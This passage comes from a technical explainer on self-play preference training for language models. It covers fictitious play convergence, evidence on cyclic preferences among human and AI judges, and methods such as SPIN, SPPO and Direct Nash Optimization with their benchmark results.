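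Swamy and colleagues use the link between regret and equilibrium to simplify training. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other to find the minimax winner, which is the equilibrium of a contest for a judge's preference. Because the contest is symmetric, two copies that start alike and learn by the same rule stay alike, so one copy is enough. In a test with three options and preferences pooled from three groups of simulated judges, their method found almost exactly the right mixture. Training on a single learned score per option typically produced a policy that chose one option nearly all the time.

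They also trained a simulated four-legged ant on a flat plane, where a rule compared where two runs ended. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice the run that ended further from the centre won. The ant learned to walk well away from the centre, and its end point kept moving around in full circles during training. Its average behaviour matched what symmetry implies about the minimax winner, but the latest policy kept changing. This directly shows the gap between the latest policy and the average in a trained neural network, though on a task built to be cyclic.

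### Training against the whole history

Averaging the versions afterwards does not work for every training rule. In the uneven game, with win rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, a program that always plays the best response to its last version cycles through rock, paper and scissors, so its average is one third each. The equilibrium is one third rock, one sixth paper and one half scissors. The average remains exploitable by 0.033, however long the program runs.

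In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, each new version is the best response to the average of all earlier versions, not just to the last one. In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, a program that starts with rock and keeps its current move when two moves tie will play rock once, paper three times, scissors six times and rock nine times, with each later run three rounds longer than the one before.

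| Rounds so far | Latest run | Rock share | Paper share | Scissors share | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × paper | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 6 × scissors | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.15 |
| 19 | 9 × rock | 53% | 16% | 32% | 0.11 |
| 31 | 12 × paper | 32% | 48% | 19% | 0.08 |
| 46 | 15 × scissors | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.07 |

The average improves because each run, though longer than the last, makes up a smaller share of the history. Every individual version still plays a single style and has an exploitability of 0.5. The average also improves slowly, and is still exploitable by 0.01 after about 1,800 rounds.

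Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the averages converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum game with finitely many options. Wang notes in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) that this proof implies the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n options. With ten options each, halving this bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate, t^(−1/2), at which halving the error takes four times as many rounds, as it does in rock, paper, scissors.

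Fictitious play converges more slowly in other games. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan found games with n options in which the error falls only as t^(−1/n), but their example needs an adversary to decide every tie. Wang removed that condition with a ten-option game in which the error falls as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first move. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono started from rock, paper, scissors and built a game for every whole number k from 2 up in which the error falls as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first move. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. At k = 4 the game has 20 options, and halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

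These games were specially constructed, and experiments had long suggested that Karlin's rate was typical. But there is no general guarantee of reasonable speed, and a language model has far more than 20 possible answers. Finite steps are again part of the problem. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) cites a proof that a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges at the rate 1/T.

Outside zero-sum games, even the average of past play can cycle. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives an example with three options per player. The first player scores a point when the two choices match. The second scores when its choice comes right after the first player's in a fixed circular order, and otherwise neither scores. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Under fictitious play, the players instead move through the six scoring combinations in a fixed order,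 and each run of one combination ends up about 1.47 times as long as the run before. By the time a run ends, it makes up about a third of the history, which is enough to keep the averages moving. They approach a loop that does not pass through the equilibrium.

When two answers compete for one judge's preference, the game is zero-sum, so Robinson's theorem applies. The game may not be zero-sum if one copy of a model writes problems and another solves them, because the two copies can be rewarded for different things. If it isn't, averaging over past versions has no general guarantee.

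### What an average policy would cost

A developer could use the average policy by keeping every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt. Each answer would take no more computation than before, but storage and memory would grow with the number of rounds. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints need 14 terabytes. Disks can hold that easily, but a service that answers quickly must keep the models in its processors' memory. Swamy and colleagues note that even two large models may be hard to hold in memory during training. Fictitious play also adds computation, because each new version needs a training run long enough to find a near-best response to all the others.

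The random choice of checkpoint has to apply to the whole answer. If the checkpoints contributed equally to each new word, an answer might begin in one checkpoint's style and continue in another's, a combination that none of them would have produced. A correct word-by-word blend gives more weight to the checkpoints that were more likely to have written the answer so far. This requires running all of them, so the developer still has to store them all.

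A developer can avoid running the mixture by training one new model to imitate it, which is called distillation. A single policy can in principle always reproduce the mixture exactly, but the developer must collect answers from every checkpoint, and the new model must learn to vary its answers in the right proportions. Errors have a limited effect. If distillation shifts 2% of the probability to the wrong answers, exploitability rises by at most 0.02.

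A more basic drawback is that the average includes the early, weaker versions. In the sky example, the starting policy has an exploitability of 0.11, and always giving answer A has an exploitability of 0. If half the rounds used the starting policy and half gave only A, the average would have an exploitability of 0.055, even though the latest model could no longer be exploited. Averaging protects against loops but slows progress where a ranking exists.

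Balduzzi and colleagues tested how much keeping old versions helps self-play in two strongly cyclic games about dividing limited resources. The final player alone did worse than the output of three methods that maintain a population of players. When they kept every player that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three methods in Colonel Blotto, a game where players spread ten coins over three areas. In the other game it still came last, but by a smaller margin.

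Developers still usually release a single model. The theoretical version of the algorithm from Swamy and colleagues returns the mixture of all versions, but the practical version returns the checkpoint that scores best on validation data. Picking the best checkpoint is sensible in a game with a clear ranking. But in rock, paper, scissors with exact best responses, every checkpoint plays only one style, so whichever one is picked has an exploitability of at least 0.5.

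## Do human and AI judges prefer answers in cycles?

A model that trains against its past versions cycles only if the judge's preferences contain a loop, so the risk depends on how common loops are. Single verdicts are poor evidence of a loop, because a judge may pick A over B, B over C and C over A by accident. The judge's preference function contains a loop only if each of those choices has a probability above one half. Over many rounds, accidental errors largely cancel, and training follows the probabilities.

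### Three ways to get a loop

An inconsistent judge can turn a sound ranking into a loop. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the judge independently gets each pair wrong with probability e. Its three verdicts form a loop with probability e(1 − e), which is 9% for a judge that errs one time in ten and 25% for one that guesses at random. If the judge is right more often than not, asking it many times and taking the majority verdict removes the loop. Repetition doesn't remove loops caused by position bias. A judge that always picks the answer listed first will choose A over B, B over C and C over A if each pair is listed in that order. If the trainer also shows each pair in the reverse order, every answer wins as often as it loses and the loop disappears.

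In the majority loop that Munos and colleagues constructed, each group cared about only one pair of answers. A loop can also arise when everyone has a complete ranking. Suppose three people rank three answers:

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. Each pair is decided 2 to 1, so whichever answer the model gives, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. Nobody has made a mistake, so asking them again would not change the result. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that Ramon Llull had made a similar argument about church elections in the thirteenth century.

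A single judge can also create a loop if different criteria decide different pairs. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate of two answers if their accuracy scores differ by at least two points, and otherwise picks the shorter. Answer A scores 9 and has 300 words, B scores 8 and has 200, and C scores 7 and has 100. B beats A and C beats B, both on length, but A beats C on accuracy. A fixed weighted sum of accuracy and length could not create a loop, because it would give each answer a single score.

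### Evidence from people

In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), Kenneth May reported asking 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. X was very intelligent, plain and well off, Y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and Z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. The students preferred X to Y by 39 to 23, Y to Z by 57 to 5, and Z to X by 33 to 29.

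Seventeen students individually chose in the same loop and none chose in the reverse one, which is hard to explain by random choice. The other 45 were consistent, and their majority preferences alone would have ranked Y first, X second and Z last. The group's loop therefore depended on students who were themselves inconsistent, so it was not a pure case of Condorcet's paradox.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles in people's preferences. He offered students five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, and showed each student every pair 20 times. A partly shaded disc showed the odds, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Most students tended to take the larger prize when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but took the better odds when choosing between the two extremes.

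Tversky had picked these eight students from a group of 18 because a preliminary session suggested that they would behave this way, so the study shows that such loops can occur, but not how often. Even that became less certain in 1985, when Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data with a corrected statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites several later studies in which human choices were transitive once the statistical model allowed for variation in those choices.

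For majorities there is also a theoretical estimate. If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three answers at random, they form a loop in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, studied what happens with more answers. They assume that every labeller has a strict ranking, drawn from what they call the Luce model. Each answer has a positive weight λ. The labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed bounds and there are at least three labellers, then for n answers

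P(at least one majority loop) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n),

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the bounds and the number of labellers. With enough answers a loop is almost certain.

The loops in this theorem come from the small panel. Under the Luce model, a randomly chosen person ranks y above y' with probability λ/(λ + λ'), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the population as a whole has no loops. When answers are similar, the majority vote of three or five people depends partly on chance, and loops become more likely as the number of answers grows. For a fixed set of answers with unequal weights, a large enough panel would almost always recover the ranking. The theorem is a good reason not to fit one score to the majority votes of a few labellers, but it does not show that a large population has cyclic preferences.

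### Evidence from AI judges

Language models now do much of the judging in preference training, and researchers can question them far more often than they can question people. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) covers long answers to questions, and *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) covers a judging model called JEV. In a replication of a political-science study, JEV compared every pair among 80 responses.

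| Source | Judge | Triples that break transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | 0.8% |

Choosing at random would give 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance and the others did much better. The figures are only roughly comparable because researchers use different definitions. The measure in *TrustJudge* (2025), for instance, also counts cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A does not tie with C.

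Even when few triples are cyclic, many prompts can have at least one loop. Eight summaries make 56 triples, and between a third and two thirds of Gupta and Kumar's documents had at least one loop, depending on the judge and the criterion. Much of this follows from the number of triples, since even a rate of 0.8%, spread evenly, would put a loop in about 36% of documents. But some documents had many more loops than others. With one judge, nearly a third of one document's triples were cyclic.

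Wasson and colleagues tested whole sets of choices instead of triples. Five models judged which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair among seven moral principles, at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders. Of the 60 resulting sets, 36 fitted a single ranking, compared with about one in 400 expected from random choices. Only eight fitted one when the model had to favour the higher-ranked option with at least 90% probability. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the model, so the loops in the other 24 sets cannot be sampling noise. The loops may well come from presentation order, because reversing it changed the ranking or the loops in 26 of 30 cases. When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over orders and severities, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. They warn that this ranking is partly a product of the averaging,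 since for three of the four models it matched none of the individual sets.

### Noise, position bias or preference?

These numbers may mean that judges have a ranking and sometimes misreport it. If so, a single score per answer would lose very little information, and trainers could treat loops as errors. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) takes this approach, using loops to identify and filter out unreliable verdicts, though it accepts that preferences over several criteria can be truly cyclic.

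Considerable evidence supports this view. Loops are concentrated among near-ties, where errors are most likely. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed loops most often when the three chatbots were similar in quality. When *JEV versus LLMs* swapped the order of two statements, the winner changed in 37% of pairs where JEV had given its choice a probability below 50%, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where the probability was above 95%. When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no loop among the win rates of 20 chatbots.

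Position bias explains a large share of the rest. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), changing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone cannot push this rate above 50%, because if a judge picks the better answer with probability p regardless of order, two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one comparison on over 96% of instructions.

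Still, these explanations don't account for every loop. GPT-4-Turbo produced loops even on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. Asking it to reason before answering reduced its position bias but increased the number of loops.

Chawla and colleagues went further by repeating every comparison among 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings, for seven models. One task was a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. One model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all cases, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the choices came from a single ranking plus noise, even with wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did.

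But their test is stricter than a search for loops. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C by at least the larger of the two margins. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C only 60%, these preferences fail the test, even though they contain no loop and A is still the best answer.

The results in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) don't show whether the loops in AI judgments are real or come from noise. Three small language models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by urgency, and the share of cyclic triples stayed about constant as the number of cases grew. In the paper's model of a noisy judge with one ranking, that share falls quickly. But the model spaces items evenly, so adding items widens the range of quality, whereas the researchers varied the number of real cases by drawing random subsets. A random triple from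 a random subset is equivalent to a random triple from the full set, so the share would have stayed constant for any judge.

Repeated measurement could show whether a given judge's preferences really form a loop. An experimenter would show the judge each of the three pairs many times, in both orders and with several wordings, and estimate a win rate for each order. A loop caused by noise fades as verdicts accumulate. A loop caused by position bias appears within one order but vanishes when the two orders are averaged. A real loop keeps all three win rates above one half in both orders, and does so again in a fresh set of verdicts. The fresh set is needed because some of the thousands of triples tested will look cyclic by luck. For the same reason, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares its count of loops with the counts expected from coin flips and from a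 fitted Bradley-Terry model.

Testing for cycles takes more data than most studies collect. Distinguishing a true win rate of 60% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 100 verdicts per pair, and distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 400. Tversky had 20 per pair. An AI judge set to give its most likely verdict will also repeat its mistakes, so repeated trials are only informative if the experimenter varies the wording. With human judges, each person should see all three pairs. Otherwise, the experimenter can't tell whether a cycle in the majority's verdicts comes from people who are individually inconsistent or from consistent people who disagree with each other.

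The low average rates are less reassuring for self-play, because a model's answers are usually compared with those of a recent version of itself, and loops are most common among answers of similar quality. However, a loop among near-ties is usually weak. If each answer beats the next only 51% of the time, a model that goes round the loop loses almost nothing.

### What "best" can mean when nothing beats everything

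There can be a clear best answer even when other answers form a loop. Liu and colleagues give a case with four answers in which A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time and C beats A 54% of the time, but D beats each of them between 51% and 53% of the time, so the model should answer D. They prove that, without ties, a Nash equilibrium that always gives one answer exists exactly when some answer beats all the others. Under the Luce model with three labellers, the chance that such an answer exists falls roughly as 1/√n.

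The minimax winner is the equilibrium of the contest for a judge's preference. When no answer beats all the others, it is a mixture of answers. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, and *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Kreweras (1965) and Fishburn (1984), among others. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the mixture gives each of the three answers a third of the time. It wins half its comparisons against every rival, whereas any single answer has a rival that beats it two times in three.

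When three options form a loop, the minimax winner chooses each with a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. May's majorities exceeded half of the 62 votes by 8 for X over Y, 26 for Y over Z and 2 for Z over X, so the minimax winner chooses X with a probability of 26/36, or 72%, Z with 22% and Y with 6%. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same votes ranks Y first because Y has the most votes in total, although 39 of the 62 students preferred X to Y. The minimax winner avoids this problem but gives the lowest probability to the option with the most votes, which many people would find strange.

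If the cycle is only noise or position bias, a model that learns the mixture varies its answers for no good reason. Even if the cycle is real, the mixture's guarantee applies to win rates over many draws, so a person who receives one answer may still prefer another.

### Several criteria at once

If merging criteria creates loops, judging each criterion separately might reduce them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back to Blackwell* on 100 prompts, each with its own checklist of requirements. Loops were less common when the judge compared answers on one requirement at a time than when it gave one verdict on the whole checklist, but they still occurred.

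When each comparison gives a separate verdict on each of several criteria, "best" needs a new definition. One demanding goal is to do as well as possible against the worst combination of opponent and criterion, but ordinary self-play doesn't work for this. Suppose A always beats B on accuracy and B always beats A on brevity. If the model must commit to a policy first, its best choice is to mix the two equally, which gives it a 25% win rate on accuracy against an opponent that always answers A. If the opponent commits first, the model can copy it and get 50% on both criteria. With a single criterion, the order of moves doesn't affect the result, and the proof that one copy of the model can play both sides relies on this.

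Zhang and colleagues get round the problem by limiting the opponent with a KL penalty of strength β towards a fixed reference model. The best opponent then has an exact formula. For criterion k, it gives answer y' with probability proportional to

π_ref(y') · exp(−P_k(π beats y')/β).

It is the reference model with extra weight on the answers that the current policy π finds hardest to beat. Substituting this opponent into the goal leaves a quantity that depends on π alone:

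V(π) = average over prompts of min_k { −β · log E[exp(−P_k(π beats y')/β)] },

where E is the average over answers y' from the reference model. The policy with the highest value is the "maximum entropy Blackwell winner". The name refers to David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in the 1950s.

Their algorithm, PROSPER, moves towards this maximum. In each round, the trainer samples answers from the current model and the reference model, and the judge compares them on every requirement. For each prompt, the trainer finds the requirement on which the current model does worst and makes answers that do well on it more likely, giving most weight to wins against the hardest opponents. V is a fixed function, and every local maximum is also a global one, so exact training has a stable target instead of a changing opponent. The researchers prove that at least one version among T rounds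 comes within about 1/√T of the best possible value, plus an error for imperfect fitting. However, the winner is robust only against opponents fairly close to the reference model.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a larger Qwen model as judge. On 500 new prompts, the same judge preferred the trained model to the original about three times in four, and to a model trained on weighted checklist scores about two times in three. On Arena-Hard, a test of general chat, the score rose from 42.4 to 49.2, while the model trained on weighted scores reached 42.5. On AlpacaEval, it rose from 37.1 to 55.4, while the weighted-score model reached 41.4. The average over five other tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 72.6 to 71.7.

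It is unclear how much of this comes from handling loops. The weighted-score method grades answers one at a time, while PROSPER compares them in pairs and concentrates on the weakest requirement, and either difference might help even if there were no loops. A version of PROSPER that used one overall verdict per comparison scored 55.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the full method. It did worse than the full method on Arena-Hard, scoring 44.2, so separate criteria seem to have helped there.

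## How do language models train against their own earlier answers?

Most self-play for language models takes one of two forms. In self-play by imitation, training compares the model's answers with answers from a fixed dataset and always treats the dataset's answers as better. In judged self-play, a judge compares answers that the model itself wrote. The difference matters for cycling because an answer's score in judged self-play depends on what the current model tends to say, so the training target changes as the model changes.

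### When the dataset always wins

The best-known imitation method is self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which earlier served as the example of a model that stopped making up figures about Southampton's commuters. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues pair the dataset's answer y with an answer y' from the current model π_t, and adjust the new model π to reduce the average of

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − β · log[π(y')/π_t(y')] ).

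This is the DPO loss with the preferred answer fixed in advance. The new model then becomes the opponent and generates new answers for the next round.

Chen and colleagues also derive the policy that exact training on this loss would produce. With p_data(y) for an answer's probability in the dataset and a step size η of 1/β, it is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · [p_data(y)/π_t(y)]^η.

Each round of training moves the model's probability for each answer toward that answer's frequency in the dataset. Once the two match, training no longer changes the model. Suppose the dataset gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the model starts at 50% each. With a step size of 0.5, the probability of A rises to 67% after one round, 74% after two and 77% after three. With a step size of 1, it reaches 80% after one round.

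SPIN trains each version of the model to match a dataset, and no judge ever chooses between two versions. The distance between a version and the dataset is a single number. In exact training with a step size of at most 1, that number falls every round until the two match, so the sequence cannot return to where it began. This holds even if readers' preferences among three styles form a loop, because SPIN would learn to use the styles in the same proportions as the dataset.

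A fixed target doesn't guarantee stable training. In each round, the formula multiplies the gap between model and dataset, measured in log-odds, by 1 − η, where η is the step size. With a step size of 2, the model in the example jumps from 50% to 94%, falls back to 50% and repeats this forever. With larger steps, the swings grow. They come from overshooting rather than cyclic preferences, and a smaller step prevents them. Steps this large are realistic. Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their DPO training, which corresponds to a step size of 10. At that setting, exact SPIN updates would make the gap nine times larger in every round, so such runs depend on the trainer stopping each round well before the loss reaches its minimum.

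In the original experiment, SPIN's gains tapered off, much as one would expect of a model approaching a fixed target. Chen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mistral 7B, which had already trained on the dataset, and 50,000 of the dataset's prompts. The model's average score on six standard tests of common sense, general knowledge, arithmetic and other areas started at 58.1. It rose by 2.7 points in the first round, by 1.3 in the second and by about one more over the next two, ending at 63.2. Training for longer within the first round did not match the gain from a second round with fresh answers. After two rounds, the model also outscored a version of the same starting model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons rated by GPT-4.

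Newer experiments are less favorable to SPIN, which scored about the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's answers. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of SPIN on three models, with five random seeds each. Averaged over four tests, Qwen3-4B rose from 63.2 to 64.8 with SPIN and to 64.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. On Mistral 7B and Qwen3-14B, SPIN beat ordinary fine-tuning by less than 0.2 points.

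### A different game inside imitation

Li and colleagues analyse SPIN as a contest between the model and a second player that assigns a reward r(y) to every answer. The second player tries to make the dataset's answers score higher than the model's, and the model tries to close the gap:

max_r min_π E_data[r(y)] − E_π[r(y)] − ψ(r),

where E_data and E_π are averages over the dataset's and the model's answers, and ψ(r) penalises or forbids extreme rewards. Researchers in robotics call this adversarial imitation learning. SPIN needs only one network for both players, because it defines the reward as β · log[π(y)/π_t(y)].

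Training like this can in principle cycle even though the dataset never changes. Once the model has corrected the differences that the reward currently picks out, the reward can shift to other differences, and the model may lose some of its earlier corrections as it adapts. Li and colleagues prove that after K rounds the average of all the policies, together with the average of all the rewards, is within a constant divided by √K of equilibrium. For the proof, they replace SPIN's logistic loss with a linear one, keep rewards within fixed bounds and let them change only gradually. They do not establish whether the latest model, which is the one people actually use, converges. For exact updates with the logistic loss, the formula above implies that the latest model converges when the step size is below 2, but a neural network makes only approximate updates.

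The constant in the proof grows with the square of the largest possible reward, and SPIN's loss doesn't limit the reward. This affected training in one SPIN run, where the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the loss pushes on the network's weights, started near 10,000 and then fell to about 0.0001. Li and colleagues propose a squared loss that pulls rewards towards a fixed positive value for dataset answers and a fixed negative value for the model's own answers. With this loss, the gradient norm mostly stayed between 10 and 100, and Qwen3-4B's average score rose to 66.7 after three rounds.

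Neither loss can take the model beyond its dataset. Li and colleagues point out that for some prompts the dataset's answer is no better than the model's, or is worse, and training then pushes the model away from a good answer. Tsai and colleagues measured this effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own answers together with answers from GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model. When GPT-4o's answer always counted as the winner, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 35.2%. It was 43.9% when the model's own answer could win if it had the higher score. Letting the model's answers win requires a judge, which makes loops possible again.

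### Rewarding an answer for beating the current model

Judged self-play usually builds on the multiplicative update from the discussion of rock, paper, scissors:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · w_t(y)), where w_t(y) = P(y beats π_t).

This update takes a minute on a calculator when there are three possible answers. A language model has too many possible answers to list, so a trainer can't calculate every win rate or the sum Z that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The trainer also can't set the probability of one answer without affecting others, because all of them depend on the same network. Three methods from 2024 approximate the update in different ways.

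Swamy and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), draws several answers from the current model and has the judge compare them. Each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an answer that beats two of three rivals gets a reward of two thirds. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the model on these rewards. In simulated robot tasks, Swamy and colleagues saved effort by comparing each new run with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This doesn't work for language, because answers to different prompts can't sensibly be compared, so the trainer needs at least two answers to every prompt.

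The earlier regret argument guarantees convergence only for the average of all of SPO's versions. When one option beats all the others by a clear margin, the error of that average falls roughly in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T, so SPO loses little in such cases. In the robot tasks with a true ranking, SPO did as well as or better than training on a learned reward. When the researchers flipped some verdicts at random, it did noticeably worse on some tasks, since it has no reward model to average out the errors. This could matter for language models because AI judges make plenty of errors, but Swamy and colleagues did not test SPO on them.

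### Fitting each answer's win rate

Reinforcement learning algorithms are hard to run stably on large models. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, therefore turn the update into a simple fitting problem. Their method has almost the same name as SPO and goes by SPPO. Taking logarithms of the update gives

log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] = η · w_t(y) − log Z.

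They replace log Z with η/2 and train the model to reduce the average of

L = ( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (w_t(y) − 1/2) )².

An answer should keep its old probability if it wins half its comparisons, become more likely if it wins more, and become less likely if it wins fewer. The constant η/2 is a good substitute for the exact normalizing constant when the step size η is small. In the sky example with a step size of 1, the target probabilities add up to 1.007 instead of 1. With a step size of 5 they add up to 1.17, so the model can't meet all the targets at once.

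DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the winning and losing answers. Training can reduce it by making both answers less likely, as long as the losing answer's probability falls further. SPPO gives each answer its own target, so the winning answer's probability should rise.

In the experiments, the model wrote five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a small judging model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared them, and the trainer kept the answers with the highest and lowest scores. PairRM reads two answers together, so its preferences can be cyclic. Each of the three rounds used about 20,000 new prompts. Llama 3 8B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 38.8% on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which corrects statistically for AI judges' tendency to favour long answers. Mistral 7B's final result was almost the same when the trainer estimated win rates from two answers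 (28.3%) instead of five (28.5%).

Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, provided the model can fit the targets exactly. The proof uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows, but the experiments used a step size of 1,000 for three rounds. At that step size, the target for an answer that wins 60% of its comparisons is about 10⁴³ times its old probability. One pass over 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate is unlikely to bring the model close to that target. The loss sets the direction in which the model changes, but the size of the change depends mostly on when training stops. The theorem therefore reveals little about these runs, which also produced no average policy for it to apply to.

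A follow-up, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts the gap between each win rate and one half according to how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning. This could be relevant to cycling because loops in AI judgments are most common among answers of similar quality, although answers can be similar in meaning but not in quality, or the reverse.

### Comparing pairs to avoid the missing sum

The term log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one answer's equation is subtracted from another's. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, use this to avoid estimating it at all. For two answers y₁ and y₂, their loss is

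L = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d),

where

q = σ( w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂) ),

d = β · log[π(y₁)/π_t(y₁)] − β · log[π(y₂)/π_t(y₂)].

The loss is smallest when d equals the difference between the two win rates, which is what the exact update requires. If y₁ wins 70% of its comparisons with the current model and y₂ wins 40%, training should move d to 0.3.

Rosset and colleagues ran a simpler version. The current model writes several answers, a stronger model adds one, and a judge ranks them. The trainer keeps only pairs with a large difference in rank and applies the DPO loss, with π_t as the reference policy. This amounts to setting q to 1. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the true q cannot exceed σ(1), or about 0.73, so the shortcut exaggerates every preference. Rosset and colleagues argue that rescaling β and using only clear-cut pairs compensates for this. With GPT-4 as the judge and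 the source of the extra answers, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from about 7% to 33%.

DPO can be used in a method designed for cyclic preferences, even though it assumes a single score per answer, because the opponent is fixed within each round. Win rates against a fixed opponent always form a ranking, whatever the judge's preferences. But the ranking is valid only for that round's opponent, so a cycle appears as changes in the ranking from round to round and can't be detected from any single round's loss.

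As with SPO and SPPO, the proof of convergence for Direct Nash Optimization applies to the average policy. Rosset and colleagues call it unrealistic to deploy that mixture, and their practical algorithm returns the version that scores best on validation data. They also describe how to adapt the method to a regularised game in which the latest policy does converge. For the ordinary game they offer a different kind of assurance, which is that each exact round beats the one before. The exact update is the policy that maximises

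P(π beats π_t) − β · KL(π ‖ π_t).

Keeping π_t unchanged would score exactly one half, since a policy ties with itself and has zero divergence from itself. The new policy must score at least as much, so

P(π_{t+1} beats π_t) ≥ 1/2 + β · KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t).

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement. They also prove that the trained model comes close to the exact update when there are enough training pairs and those pairs cover the answers that matter.

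### An independent re-implementation

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published their own version of Direct Nash Optimization, built from the original description. They had done the training runs in 2024. They split about 64,000 prompts into three parts, one for each round. The model wrote five answers per prompt, GPT-4o supplied a sixth, and GPT-4o then graded all six from 0 to 6. The researchers normally trained on a pair of answers if the better one scored at least 5 and the other scored at least two points lower. They ran the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613, an older model.

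| Model and round | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, start | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Llama, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 3,281 |
| Llama, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 3,626 |
| Llama, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Mistral, start | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Mistral, round 1 | 9.9% | 33.6% | 2,424 |
| Mistral, round 2 | 13.6% | 38.7% | 5,365 |
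| Mistral, round 3 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |

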